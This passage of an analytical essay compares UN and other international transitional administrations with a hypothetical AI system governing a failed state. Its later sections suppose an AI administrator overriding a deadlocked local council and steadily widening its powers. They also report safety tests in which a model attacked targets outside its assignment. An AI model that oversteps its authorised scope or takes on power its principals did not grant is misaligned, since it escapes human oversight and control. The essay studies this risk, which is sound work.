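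Riots across Kosovo killed 19 people in March 2004 and brought the policy to an end. A UN review later that year made Kosovo's status a higher priority. In November 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari to lead talks, and his report followed in March 2007. The Security Council could not agree on a resolution based on his plan, and Kosovo declared independence without one in February 2008. UNMIK thus lost its power because the people it governed acted while the Council, which oversaw it, was still deadlocked.

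UNU-WIDER's *Neotrusteeship in Post-Conflict States* offers a rival explanation for the difference between Kosovo and East Timor. It attributes Kosovo's troubles largely to divided leadership, since the UN, NATO and the EU shared responsibility there, whereas the UN alone was in charge in East Timor. The two missions had similar budgets, and Kosovo received nearly three times as much development aid overall, so a shortage of money does not explain the difference.

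However, UNU-WIDER is mainly explaining why Kosovo stayed poor and badly governed, and a poor territory can still become independent. Kosovo's undecided status more directly explains why the UN stayed so long. UNU-WIDER also describes the UN's tasks in East Timor as inherently open-ended, and East Timor needed almost everything a state needs. Yet the UN had an agreed goal there and gave up its authority within three years, which suggests that a narrow task helps an administration end but is not essential.

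Mostar and Iraq are exceptions in the other direction. The EU left Mostar while its city government was still unsettled, and the Americans dissolved their authority in Iraq during an insurgency. A principal determined to leave can do so whether or not anyone is ready to take over.

### Losing authority without closing the office

UNMIK gradually lost its authority after Kosovo's new constitution took effect in June 2008, but the Security Council never abolished the mission, which was still open in 2025. Using June 2008 as the end date is therefore a judgement about when UNMIK stopped governing. The administration would count as ongoing if it ended only when the mission closed.

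In Brčko, the supervisor suspended his functions in 2012 and closed his office. He did not abolish the post, and later deputies to the High Representative held the title. Suspended authority can be revived, so Brčko's exit is less final than East Timor's.

Bosnia's High Representative, Christian Schmidt, resigned in June 2026 under pressure from the Trump administration, according to 24 Chasa's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*, but his office stayed open. Mondo's *Krišok poručio* reports that Louis Crishock, an American diplomat, became acting High Representative and said he would carry out the mandate in full until governments agreed on a successor.

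The governments choosing a new High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina were slow to agree. *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (Šajinović 2026) attributes the delay to differences between Washington and European countries, and argues that no successor will have real power without their joint support. *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* (Milojević) reports that experts see the interim appointment as a sign of deeper disagreement among Western governments. An administration can keep all its legal powers after losing its head and much of its influence.

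The same distinction applies to an AI system, so fully ending its rule would require both revoking its legal authority and switching it off. Officials could go on following the recommendations of a system that had lost its authority but was still running, and a successor government could switch the system on again if the law that lets it govern were still in place.

### What the research says about exit

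For a long time researchers paid more attention to how these missions began than to how they ended. *Exit Strategies and State Building*, edited by the political scientist Richard Caplan, was meant to fill that gap with studies by sixteen scholars and practitioners.

One reason to treat exit as a process is that a departing administration often leaves weak institutions behind, so other missions follow it. In Eastern Slavonia, the follow-on mission was a group of police monitors. In East Timor, the UN ended its authority at independence in 2002, as planned, several years before the new state could keep order without help. A smaller UN support mission followed, but the last peacekeepers left in 2005, and new violence brought foreign troops back a year later.

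Fearon and Laitin call the search for an exit strategy "delusional" if it means handing full control of domestic security to local authorities by a fixed date in the near future. They argue that exit requires a state that can stop insurgents from seizing the countryside, and the lack of such a state is often a cause or a result of the war. Foreign troops can make such a state harder to build, because a leader they protect may fear that a stronger local army would encourage them to leave and would also arm his rivals.

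Their remedy is to make the reconstructed state pay a growing share of the peacekeeping costs from its own taxes once basic security has returned. Local leaders would then gain revenue by taking over the work. Taxpayers would also have a reason to watch how officials spend the money.

For Bosnia and Kosovo, where people disputed the borders, Fearon and Laitin doubted that full sovereignty was the right goal. They suggested tying such places into many international organisations, which would monitor the peace for a long time. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) objected that this was closer to "nation-ending" than to nation-building. Fearon and Laitin admitted that the idea was plausible partly because Europe, unlike the neighbours of most failed states, has so many such organisations.

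Even so, they were relatively optimistic about trusteeship. They argued that it had worked much better in the 1990s than most people appreciated, and pointed to Eastern Slavonia, Cambodia and Namibia. *Why International Trusteeship Fails*, by the political scientists David Lake and Christopher Fariss, is much gloomier. It compares states under trusteeship with similar states that were not, using how well they provided public services to measure state capacity. It finds no evidence that trusteeship improved capacity, and its explanation is that trustees and local politicians both pursue their own interests. Lake's later book is also pessimistic. According to a review in IGCC's *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, it starts from the observation that state-building fails more often than it succeeds.

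The two views can be reconciled, because a mission can stop a war, hold an election and leave, which Fearon and Laitin would count in its favour, without leaving behind a state that runs better schools or clinics. There have also been few trusteeships, so a comparison that finds no benefit cannot rule out a modest one. But the research does undermine the assumption that an administration will become unnecessary if it governs for long enough.

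### Which of these conditions would AI rule have?

A failed state has an advantage over Kosovo because its legal existence is usually not in dispute, so on paper authority would return to the state itself. But it would be hard to decide who speaks for that state. In Cambodia, the UN organised an election during its 18-month administration, but the party that came second still controlled most of the army and police and bargained its way into a shared government. An AI system could run an election competently, and perhaps more cheaply than the UN did, but it could not make an armed faction accept defeat. If no faction accepted defeat, there would be nobody to hand power to.

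An AI system governing a collapsed state would also have a broader task than the administrators of Eastern Slavonia had. Eastern Slavonia's courts could join Croatia's existing judiciary, but the AI system would be asked to supply one. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* finds that foreign state-builders have depended heavily on whatever capacity existed before they arrived, and that the societies thought to need strong institutions most have been the hardest to administer from outside. An AI system might depend less on local offices, since it could do much of their paperwork itself. It could then govern where human administrators would have failed, but a country with so little capacity would also be the least able to take the work back.

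A principal could easily set an end date for an AI system's authority, and could even program that authority to expire. Automatic expiry would go further than any UN mandate, because nobody would have to vote to end the system's authority. But customs officers would still have to collect duties afterward, and police would still need orders. If no local body could direct them, the principal would face strong pressure to extend the date, as the Security Council did in East Timor.

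Local pressure on an AI system to leave might also be weaker. Permanent foreign rule has been close to taboo since the UN General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonial independence, and people under international administration have used that taboo to demand that the administration end. In Kosovo, the protest movement against UNMIK called itself Vetëvendosje ("Self-determination"). If a country's own nominal government had installed the AI system, officials could describe the system's rule as domestic, and a movement like Vetëvendosje would have no foreign governor whose departure it could demand.

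## What made people obey the administrators, and what would make them obey an AI system?

Decrees alone rarely made people obey a transitional administrator. Obedience also depended on foreign soldiers, cooperative local leaders, or money that people needed. An AI system governing a failed state would depend on the same things. It might need fewer soldiers if it controlled salaries and aid, but it would still need them against armed groups with their own income.

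In July 1999 the head of the UN mission in Kosovo ordered the courts to apply the law that had been in force before NATO's bombing began that March. Many Albanian judges refused because they saw it as the law of Serbian repression. The UN had the legal power to overrule them but nobody else to staff the courts, so in December it restored the law that had been in force in March 1989. An AI system could draft the judgments itself, so a refusal by judges would hinder it less, but it would still need people to carry out evictions and arrests.

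### How many soldiers the administrations had

The number of foreign troops per thousand inhabitants varied widely. In the table below, the troop figures for Bosnia and Kosovo are from NATO, the figure for East Timor is the ceiling the Security Council authorised, and the figure for Iraq is from the Brookings Institution's *Iraq Index*. The ratios are rough because the population figures are approximate.

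| Territory | Foreign troops at peak | Population | Troops per thousand people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1996 | 60,000 | 3.6 million | 17 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 50,000 | 2 million | 25 |
| East Timor, 2000 | 9,000 | 800,000 | 11 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 170,000 | 25 million | 7 |

James Quinlivan, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argued in 1995 that difficult operations had needed about 20 soldiers and police per thousand people. Iraq was far below that ratio and had an insurgency within months. But East Timor was also well below it and stayed mostly calm under UN rule, because the Indonesian army had left and most of the population wanted the UN there. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later examined 171 campaigns against insurgents and found no ratio above which success became reliable. Troop numbers matter, but the number an administrator needs depends heavily on how many people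 want to resist.

NATO commanded the troops in Bosnia and Kosovo, so the administrators, the High Representative in Bosnia and the head of UNMIK in Kosovo, had to ask it for help.

### Kosovo in March 2004

By early 2004 NATO had cut its force in Kosovo to about 18,000, or roughly nine soldiers per thousand people. On 16 March Albanian media reported that Serbs had chased three Albanian boys to their deaths in the river Ibar, a claim that UN investigators could not confirm. Over the next two days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Failure to Protect* (2004), about 51,000 people took part in 33 riots. They burned at least 550 homes and 27 Orthodox churches and monasteries, and displaced some 4,100 people, mostly Serbs.

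The peacekeepers often failed to intervene. Rioters burned the Serb houses in the village of Svinjare, a few hundred metres from a large French base. In Prizren, German soldiers did not come when the UN police asked for help. Some contingents had no riot equipment, and some governments had restricted what their soldiers could do.

Kosovo's ratio of nine soldiers per thousand people was not much lower than East Timor's. The two differed more in consent, since many Kosovo Albanians had by then lost patience with a mission that would not discuss independence. As long as the majority cooperated, the UN needed few soldiers to govern, and nobody could see how weak its position had become.

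An AI system might have noticed the crowds gathering earlier than the UN did, perhaps from phone traffic. That would have helped in some towns, but the soldiers near Svinjare needed orders and equipment to act, not a better warning. An AI administrator that relied on borrowed troops could have the same problem.

### The Board of Peace in Gaza

Gaza is the current example of legal authority without obedience. In November 2025 the Security Council approved a US-led body, the Board of Peace, to oversee the territory after two years of war between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza. More than a year later, the new administration had not begun to govern.

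The Board has broad legal powers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) endorses President Trump's plan for ending the war and welcomes the Board as a "transitional administration". The Board may supervise a committee of Palestinian experts that is to run the civil service day to day. It may also set up an International Stabilization Force with authority to use "all necessary measures" within international law. These authorisations last until 31 December 2027 unless the Council decides otherwise. Thirteen Council members voted for the resolution, and Russia and China abstained (Southey, *The Security Council as Architect?*, 2025). The Palestinian Authority, which administers parts of the West Bank, is supposed to take over once it has completed reforms, but no date has been set.

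Trump chairs the Board, and 28 states had joined by May 2026. A separate Gaza Executive Board includes his son-in-law Jared Kushner, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and Turkey's foreign minister. Nickolay Mladenov, a Bulgarian diplomat, is the Board's High Representative for Gaza, and an American general, Jasper Jeffers, commands the force. Ali Shaath, a civil engineer and former Palestinian Authority official, leads the Palestinian committee, which is meant to have fifteen members. Early in 2026, Bouri's *Who Will Govern Gaza?* listed twelve confirmed members, with portfolios from water to the judiciary.

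The Board's legal status is disputed. It describes itself as an international organisation, and the resolution gives it international legal personality. But Hassan (2026), in *The Board of Peace Plan for Gaza*, reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, confirmed that it is not a public international organisation. She calls it effectively Trump's personal enterprise, because its charter gives him almost complete control of its agenda and budget. The Board's status and Trump's control over it matter a good deal for accountability, but the Board has failed to govern because other people control the territory.

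Hamas was the committee's first obstacle. The Board's first progress report, which the Center for Israel Education (2026) reproduces, lists three conditions for the committee's success: no rival authorities in Gaza, adequate and predictable funding, and a working environment across the whole territory. In May 2026 the Board acknowledged that none of these conditions had been met and mainly blamed Hamas, which refused to disarm. In July, however, Hamas dissolved its administrative body and offered to hand over to the committee, leaving only technical and professional staff in their posts. Shaath replied that he was ready but needed a single authority, a single law and a single armed force, according to Xinhua's *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern Gaza* (2026). On 30 July Hamas and other factions accepted a plan to give up their weapons in stages while Israeli troops withdrew.

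Israel then became the main obstacle. Its government rejected the staged plan and insisted that Hamas disarm first. It would not let the committee in or let police recruits leave for training in Egypt. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* recounts that Israel's security cabinet had reportedly approved a small deployment of the international force in July, but that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put it on hold under pressure from far-right ministers.

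On 24 November 2026 Mladenov wrote to Netanyahu, warning that the Board might hand its mandate back to the UN. Magid (2026) reports in *Board of Peace warns PM it will return Gaza mandate* that Mladenov asked only for what Netanyahu had already accepted, and set no deadline. According to Yeni Şafak, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Mladenov raised the possibility of giving up the mandate immediately. This was an unusual threat for an administrator, since leaving would have returned responsibility for two million people to Israel, Hamas, the UN or the Palestinian Authority.

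The threat had some effect. Five days later Israel's security cabinet approved a pilot deployment whose only mission was to disarm Hamas. But The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026) reports that the decision did not cover the committee's entry or the police. On 3 December Jeffers said that up to 500 soldiers would deploy within 60 days to Rafah, a largely destroyed city under Israeli military control. He expected them to have little contact with civilians, most of whom live in the third of Gaza that Hamas controls, according to The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*.

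That would be about one soldier for every 4,000 people. The long-term plan is for 20,000 troops and 12,000 Palestinian police, which would give Gaza nearly ten soldiers per thousand people, close to East Timor's ratio. But East Timor had no equivalent of Hamas, and Kobi Michael, an Israeli security researcher quoted by Arab News, said he saw no country willing to fight Hamas to disarm it.

Sources differ on whether the committee is already inside Gaza. Mladenov said in September that it had a presence there, Ynet reported. But the Board's report of 17 November said that the committee had not entered, according to Fakti's *Hamas criticizes delay to transitional administration in Gaza*. On 2 December, a committee member said that nobody had given it an entry date, according to The National's *Gaza's shadow government draws up plans for emergency relief* (2026). The same day, Shaath was still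 hoping that it could "begin its work inside Gaza", according to JNS's *Gaza administrative committee welcomes stabilization force arrangements* (2026). Mladenov may have meant that a few staff or local contacts were there. Either way, the committee was not governing, according to the later accounts.

The Board is also short of money. It has $17 billion in pledges but had collected only $280 million by the end of November, about a ninth of what it wants for its first six months of recovery projects. Meanwhile, Hamas has reasserted control over much of the population, and rival militias have appeared, some with Israeli backing.

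### Electricity, networks and people to enforce decisions

An AI system could avoid part of the committee's problem because it would not need a visa to operate in Gaza. It could run on computers abroad, much as the committee works from Cairo, and send instructions to anyone in Gaza with a working phone. But it could not open a border crossing, bring in pipes or stop an armed group from taxing shopkeepers, and residents would have little reason to obey an administrator that could do none of these things.

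An AI system would also struggle to reach people in many collapsed or war-torn states. The World Bank estimated that in 2023 under 10% of people had access to electricity in South Sudan, under 20% in the Central African Republic, about half in Somalia and about three-quarters in Yemen. DataReportal, which compiles figures on digital use, estimated in early 2024 that 12% of people were online in South Sudan, 11% in the Central African Republic, 28% in Somalia and 18% in Yemen. Access has probably grown since, but at those rates an AI system that relied on the internet would have missed most of the population in all four countries.

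Whoever controls the territory can also cut off people who have internet access. In September 2025 the Taliban shut down the internet across Afghanistan for about two days, which stopped flights and disrupted banks. An AI system governing from servers in another country would have lost contact with its officials. Satellite links would make people harder to cut off, but soldiers can confiscate the terminals.

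Somalia shows that weak infrastructure is less of a barrier than these figures suggest. Its mobile money services work through simple menus on basic phones, without an internet connection. The World Bank reported in 2018 that about 73% of Somalis over the age of 15 used them, in a country whose central government had collapsed in 1991. Private telephone companies built the system, and people adopted it because cash was unsafe and the national currency was full of counterfeits. An AI system that controlled such a network could reach most adults but might not be able to govern them, since the Islamist group al-Shabaab has kept collecting taxes across much of the country despite the spread of digital payments.

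Administrators are also limited by poor records, because they have to know who people are to tax them or pay them benefits. Somalia began issuing a modern national identity card only in 2023. An AI system could assemble a register from phone accounts and aid lists faster than human clerks, but the register would omit people without phones and list some families twice.

For the near future, an AI administrator would probably need a human police force to enforce its decisions, and therefore a way to make the police obey. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, desert or take bribes, which is a reason to use machines instead. Drones can already watch a road or attack a vehicle, but they are much less useful for searching a house, protecting a witness or settling a dispute over a well. They also need spare parts, secure bases and people to maintain them, and armed groups can buy them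 too.

### Control through payments

The most obvious way to make people obey is to pay the police and soldiers. In March 2001 Croat nationalists in Bosnia declared self-rule, and thousands of Croat soldiers left the joint army after the nationalists promised to pay them. In April the High Representative, Wolfgang Petritsch, sent officials to take over Hercegovačka banka, which he suspected of financing the movement. Crowds attacked the officials and took some of them hostage. Petritsch gained control of the money only after NATO troops returned with armoured vehicles twelve days later and seized the bank's records. Because the movement then ran short of money, most of the soldiers went back to their barracks within a few months.

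An AI system could secure obedience more easily at the start if it ran a digital network that already carried wages and aid. Without sending anyone to a bank, it could stop one officer's salary within seconds or reduce aid to a district that ignored its orders. Human administrators could also withhold money, but they needed clerks to decide whom to punish, and clerks are slow and sometimes object. Control of payments is therefore one of the few sources of obedience that would probably be stronger under an AI system. It would be strongest where people have no other income. In Gaza, where unemployment is about 80%, control of aid would give an administrator great power over families, even without the digital currency that some planners have proposed.

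Control over payments works less well on people with guns, who can take the money even when the payment system works as designed. In 2009 the Afghan government began paying some police officers by mobile phone. Several thought they had received a raise of about 30%, because their superiors had been stealing part of their wages. One commander reportedly ordered his men to hand over their phones and PINs so that he could collect the money himself.

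Identity checks can meet the same resistance. In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended part of its aid in Sanaa, Yemen's capital, because the Houthi authorities there would not accept a biometric registration system meant to prevent theft. The suspension affected about 850,000 people and ended in August after the two sides reached an agreement. The agency had leverage because the Houthis needed the food, but it also wanted to feed people, which limited how long it could withhold aid. An AI system that cared about the population would have the same weakness, while one that did not could withhold aid much longer.

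Another government or an armed group can also pay the people an administration is trying to govern. For years Serbia paid teachers, doctors and officials in northern Kosovo, and many of them kept working in Serbian institutions rather than those of UNMIK or the Kosovo government. An AI system would face similar competition from any armed group that could tax a mine or a port, or from a neighbouring state that wanted influence.

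Payments and aid could therefore get civil servants and poor families to obey without an army, but probably not well-funded fighters. An outside power could lend its own forces to deal with those fighters, as the United States did in Iraq, where it both ran the civil administration and supplied most of the troops. That is simpler than assembling a coalition. In Gaza, by contrast, the United States commands the stabilisation force but says it will not send its own soldiers into the territory. One powerful backer could impose an AI system on a country whose people did not want it. The backer's soldiers would still take orders from their own officers, so the backer could stop enforcing the system's decisions by keeping its troops in their barracks.

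## Why did administrators' powers grow, and would an AI system's?

Administrators' powers grew mainly because local politicians could not agree, and giving orders was quicker than waiting for them. The High Representative arrived in Bosnia in 1995 to oversee a peace agreement. By the summer of 1999, the holder of that office had removed an elected president and chosen the national anthem. An AI system governing a failed state would face the same pressure to give orders, even if it did not seek power, and it could give them much faster than a human office.

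### How the High Representative got the Bonn powers

Annex 10 of the Dayton agreement gave the High Representative the modest job of monitoring the civilian side of the peace settlement, coordinating the agencies working on it and helping to resolve difficulties. It gave him no explicit power to impose laws or dismiss officials. But it made him the final authority on its interpretation, including the extent of his own powers.

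The first High Representative, Carl Bildt, issued no binding decisions. Nationalist politicians blocked much of what the agreement required, including common institutions and the return of refugees. The Peace Implementation Council, the group of governments and organisations that oversees the agreement, responded by strengthening the office in stages (van Willigen, *Building Sustainable Institutions?*, 2009). In November 1996 the Council said the High Representative could publish his own interpretation when the parties disagreed. In May 1997 it let him suspend media that persistently violated the agreement. That October Bildt's successor, Carlos Westendorp, had NATO troops occupy the Bosnian Serb broadcaster's transmission towers.

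The council met again in Bonn in December 1997. Westendorp told it that two years after the war Bosnia still had no common passport or licence plate, no new flag and no currency of its own. The council welcomed his intention to use his authority to interpret the agreement by "making binding decisions, as he judges necessary". These could include interim laws and action against officials who obstructed the agreement. Later decisions still cite the council's wording, including the *Decision Preventing the Entry into Force of the Law on Amendments* by the Office of the High Representative (OHR).

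The council therefore treated the Bonn powers as something Westendorp already had under Annex 10. Critics dispute that reading. Banning (2014), in *The ‘Bonn Powers’ of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, calls the powers' legal basis a "figment". Every High Representative since Bonn has still used them.

### More than 900 decisions

On 16 December 1997, days after the meeting, Westendorp imposed a citizenship law because the Bosnian authorities had missed the council's deadline for adopting one. The table counts the decisions on the Office's list. Van Willigen counted those up to September 2008, and the later figures come from OHR's *Decisions of the High Representative* and a 2026 copy of the same list, *HR`s Decisions*.

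| Period | Decisions | High Representative |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 (from 16 December) | 1 | Westendorp |
| 1998 | 29 | Westendorp |
| 1999 | 90 | Westendorp, then Wolfgang Petritsch |
| 2000 | 86 | Petritsch |
| 2001 | 54 | Petritsch |
| 2002 | 153 | Petritsch, then Paddy Ashdown |
| 2003 | 96 | Ashdown |
| 2004 | 158 | Ashdown |
| 2005 | 91 | Ashdown |
| 2006 | 57 | Ashdown, then Christian Schwarz-Schilling |
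| 2007 | 37 | Schwarz-Schilling, then Miroslav Lajčák |
| 2008 (to 5 September) | 12 | Lajčák |
| September 2008 to August 2014 | Roughly 40 to 70 in total | Lajčák, then Valentin Inzko |
| 2015 to 2020 | 0 | Inzko |
| 2021 | 1 | Inzko |
| 2022 | 8 | Christian Schmidt |
| 2023 | 11 | Schmidt |
| 2024 | 3 | Schmidt |
| 2025 | 3 | Schmidt |

The range for 2008 to 2014 is an estimate from the length of the list, and a few of the recent entries are notices or corrections. The entries also vary widely in importance. According to the OHR list, between February and July 1999 Westendorp removed the president of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority part of Bosnia, settled the design of a canton's seal, and extended the deadlines for claiming socially owned apartments three times. Once he had taken over the rules on housing, he had to keep adjusting them.

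Dismissals caused the most controversy. Westendorp made the first in March 1998, when he removed the mayor of Stolac for obstructing the return of Bosniak refugees. Petritsch removed 22 officials in one day in November 1999, and in the summer of 2004 Ashdown removed about 60, mainly for failing to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal in The Hague. Van Willigen counted 864 decisions, of which 243 concerned removals or suspensions, although that figure includes some reinstatements. The dismissed officials had no right of appeal.

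Ashdown was the most active High Representative, issuing 446 decisions in 43 months, about one every three days. The pace slowed in his last year. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommended a review of the dismissals, and Ashdown began to lift the bans that kept dismissed officials out of public life. Inzko had lifted nearly all of them by June 2011. In *The Silent Passing Of Bosnian Proconsulship*, Matthew Parish, a former legal adviser to the Office, took this as an admission that the Office no longer had the moral authority to dismiss anyone. Inzko lifted the last bans in August 2014 and then issued no decisions for almost seven years.

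But the High Representatives had only stopped using their powers, and they still claimed the same legal authority. When Inzko lifted one politician's ban in 2009, he still declared that High Representatives' decisions override any domestic law that contradicts them (OHR's *Notice of Decision by the High Representative to Lift the Ban* (2009)). Inzko and then Schmidt did not need to ask for new authority when they began imposing laws again. Louis Crishock, the acting High Representative, said in July 2026 that he too held the Bonn powers (Čavrag's *Krišok* (2026)).

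### How deadlock led to more decisions

In February 1998 the Office sent Bosnia's parliament a draft law on foreign investment. The lower house took it off the agenda, and Westendorp imposed the law about three weeks after submitting the draft. Bargaining would have taken longer and might have failed, whereas imposed laws took effect immediately. They were formally interim, but parliament could make them permanent only by adopting them without amendments, so its members had little left to negotiate.

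Once politicians expect an administrator to impose a law, they have less reason to vote for it. Suppose a party would gain ten points from a law but lose two with its voters for supporting it, and its vote is decisive. If nobody else can pass the law, the party should support it, for a net gain of eight. If there is a 90% chance that the administrator will impose the law anyway, the party gains nine points on average by blocking it and loses none with its voters. With these numbers, the party does better by blocking whenever the chance of imposition is above 80%.

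The Bosnian record fits this reasoning but does not prove it. In 2005 the parties failed for six months to agree on a director for the State Border Service, so the Office appointed one. They may have been avoiding an awkward choice, or each may have been holding out for its own candidate. Many Bosnian Serb politicians sincerely opposed a stronger central state and would have blocked laws creating one whatever they expected the High Representative to do. Better evidence would be a case in which a party privately wanted a law, voted against it and was relieved when the High Representative imposed it.

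The evidence is clearer that deadlock and defiance led to further powers. In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly voted to stop applying the rulings of Bosnia's Constitutional Court and to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions in its official gazette. Schmidt, who had started by enforcing the peace agreement, blocked both laws on 1 July and protected his own authority by making it a crime to defy his decisions. In 2025 a court used that provision to sentence Milorad Dodik, then Republika Srpska's president, to a year in prison and ban him from office for six years, according to MIA's *High Representative Christian Schmidt leaving Bosnia, says German paper*.

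A dispute over money in 2025 followed a similar course. A debt to a construction company had put the central bank and other key state institutions at risk, and the treasury and the Council of Ministers had failed to make progress on it, according to OHR's *High Representative Takes Action to Safeguard Functionality of the Bosnia and Herzegovina*. That July Schmidt imposed a solution and also found money for voter-identification and vote-counting equipment. The finance minister then would not authorise carrying unspent funds over into the next year. In February 2026 Schmidt issued an "authentic interpretation" of his decision that allowed the deputy minister to sign instead, according to OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026). The Office's list has no separate entry for this interpretation, so it understates how often Schmidt intervened.

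Temporary measures can also last a long time when the underlying dispute continues. In December 2007 Lajčák amended a temporary ban on disposing of state property because Bosnian authorities had failed for three years to agree on how to divide it. Schmidt amended the ban again in 2022, and in May 2026 he reported that there was still no agreement.

The years from 2015 to 2020 were a partial test of what happens when an administrator stops imposing laws. If the Bonn powers had been the main cause of deadlock, local politicians should have started to compromise. They mostly did not, and disputes such as the one over state property remained unresolved. But the Office stayed open and kept its powers, so politicians could still hope, or fear, that a High Representative would use them again. Restraint alone was therefore not enough to end the deadlock, but this period doesn't show what would have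 happened if the powers had been abolished.

### The European Raj and its defenders

The best-known criticism of the High Representative's rule is Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin's *Travails of the European Raj* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2003), which compares it to Britain's indirect rule of India. In both, outsiders set the agenda for reform, imposed it and punished people who resisted, confident that they knew what was best for the population. Knaus and Martin also complained that the Office could create institutions without having to estimate what they would cost Bosnian taxpayers. Administrators who don't have to fund their decisions or face voters over them are likely to make too many.

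The High Representatives replied that local democracy could not work while the people who had divided the country still ran it. Petritsch said he regretted dismissing the 22 officials in 1999 but had concluded that Bosnians could not take ownership of reform while obstructionists held power. Ashdown argued that outsiders who act as a government, even temporarily, must accept all of a government's responsibilities. He pointed out that by the time he left, Bosnia had a single customs service, value added tax, a state intelligence agency answerable to parliament, and one army in place of rival forces.

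Those were large achievements, and van Willigen notes that Bosnians trusted the Office more than their own institutions. But a government is responsible for almost everything, so by Ashdown's argument an administrator who accepts a government's responsibilities can justify almost any new power. Willner-Reid wrote in *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings* (2006) that constant use of the powers for ever more varied purposes had turned a supervisor into something close to a governor. The number of decisions was falling by then, but the description fits the period from 1998 to 2004 well.

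### Authority creep in East Timor

In East Timor, the administrator, Sergio Vieira de Mello, centralised power without facing the obstruction that Westendorp had. His mandate gave him full legal powers and required him to consult the Timorese closely, but let him decide how far to share power with them. Ford and Oppenheim say transitional administrators tend to use the discretion in their mandates to centralise authority, which they call "authority creep".

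The National Council of Timorese Resistance, which had led the independence movement, proposed a modest role for Timorese in the administration. Vieira de Mello set this aside and recruited a separate civil service. After complaints, he created a consultative council whose advice he could ignore. After more complaints, he formed a larger council and a cabinet that included Timorese ministers, but he kept the final say. Ford and Oppenheim report that in December 2000 the Timorese cabinet members threatened to resign, calling themselves "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic".

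Some evidence supports Vieira de Mello. Peter Galbraith, an American diplomat who served in the administration, wrote that neither Vieira de Mello nor UN headquarters ever overturned a decision of the transitional government, although ministers without staff or money could make few decisions to overturn. Vieira de Mello also resisted proposals to have experts write the constitution and left it to an elected assembly.

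Ford and Oppenheim think the administrators centralised power partly to save time. Donors and local people expected quick results, and building a consensus was slow. In Kosovo, UN officials reacted angrily when local leaders took the initiative, and said the mission had no time for delays. In 2003 the head of the mission signed a free trade agreement with Albania on Kosovo's behalf, using a power that normally belongs to states. A short deadline, which is supposed to keep an administration temporary, can therefore encourage administrators to take more power while they govern.

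### Why international organisations expand

The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international organisations' powers can grow even when officials are not greedy for power. In their account, these organisations have authority because people see them as impartial experts. This lets them define what counts as a problem, and they tend to define problems in ways that their own methods can solve. When the International Monetary Fund's programmes failed to stabilise countries' finances, for example, its staff concluded that the causes lay deeper in the domestic economy, and they began setting conditions on more of it.

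The Peace Implementation Council reasoned similarly about Bosnia. In 1998 it said the country would collapse without the "scaffolding of international support". In 2000 it credited recent progress largely to international efforts and complained that reforms were slow. Both progress and the lack of it therefore served to justify more intervention. In May 2026 OHR (2026) still described its work as essential because Bosnia had not completed critical reforms.

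The theory explains the growth up to 2004 better than the decline afterwards. Outside criticism and changes of High Representative evidently mattered too. Ashdown averaged more than ten decisions a month, while Lajčák, who took office 17 months after Ashdown left, averaged about two.

### Would the same thing happen to an AI system?

None of these papers is about AI systems, but most of what they describe does not depend on the administrator being human. An AI system might have authority over the budget of a collapsed state, with a council of local factions that must approve spending on schools. If the council is deadlocked in September, the system can keep negotiating or release the money without its approval. A system that cares about children's education has a good reason to release it. If it does, the factions will know the next year that the schools will open whatever they do, so none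 of them has to accept a compromise that its supporters dislike.

An AI system could make this worse by behaving well. The party in the example, which gains ten points from a law, blocks it if it is sure enough that someone else will impose it. Human administrators were unpredictable because they hesitated, went on leave and were sometimes short of staff. An AI system that reliably stepped in to prevent harm would bring the chance of imposition close to 100%, so no party would have a reason to lose votes by supporting an unpopular law.

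Issuing a decision would also take an AI system almost no work. Even in its busiest year, the Office issued only 158 decisions, and its lawyers had to draft many of the laws themselves. An AI system could draft 158 laws in an afternoon and revise them the next day. The High Representatives had to leave most government business to Bosnians because they had limited staff. An AI system would largely avoid that limit, although people would still have to carry out its decisions.

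Time pressure might also push an AI system further towards giving orders. It could consult thousands of people at once, which no UN mission could do, so it might understand their views much better than Vieira de Mello's staff did. But it could not make rival leaders trust each other faster. As the system became quicker at everything else, waiting for local agreement would account for more of the total delay.

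Changes of personnel might restrain an AI system less than they restrained human administrators. Bosnia had a new High Representative every few years, and some of them thought their predecessors had intervened too much. An AI system could stay in office indefinitely with the same approach, unless its principal replaced or retrained it. On the other hand, a developer could train a system to be more restrained than Ashdown, and it might keep to that policy more consistently than a series of diplomats would. Local politicians would then know that waiting for the system to act was pointless. But the principal would be tempted to change the policy when restraint meant leaving schools closed or an election unfunded.

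An AI system might also exceed its authority without any push from local politics. In simulated tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

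The simulated attacks were cyberattacks, so the 29.2% figure is weak evidence of how often a system running a ministry would overstep. The result does show that a capable system may take steps nobody asked for. OpenAI's decision is partly reassuring, because the company found the problem before release and held the model back. A failed state would depend on its supplier to do the same, since it would probably have nobody able to run such tests.

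### Could software permissions prevent it?

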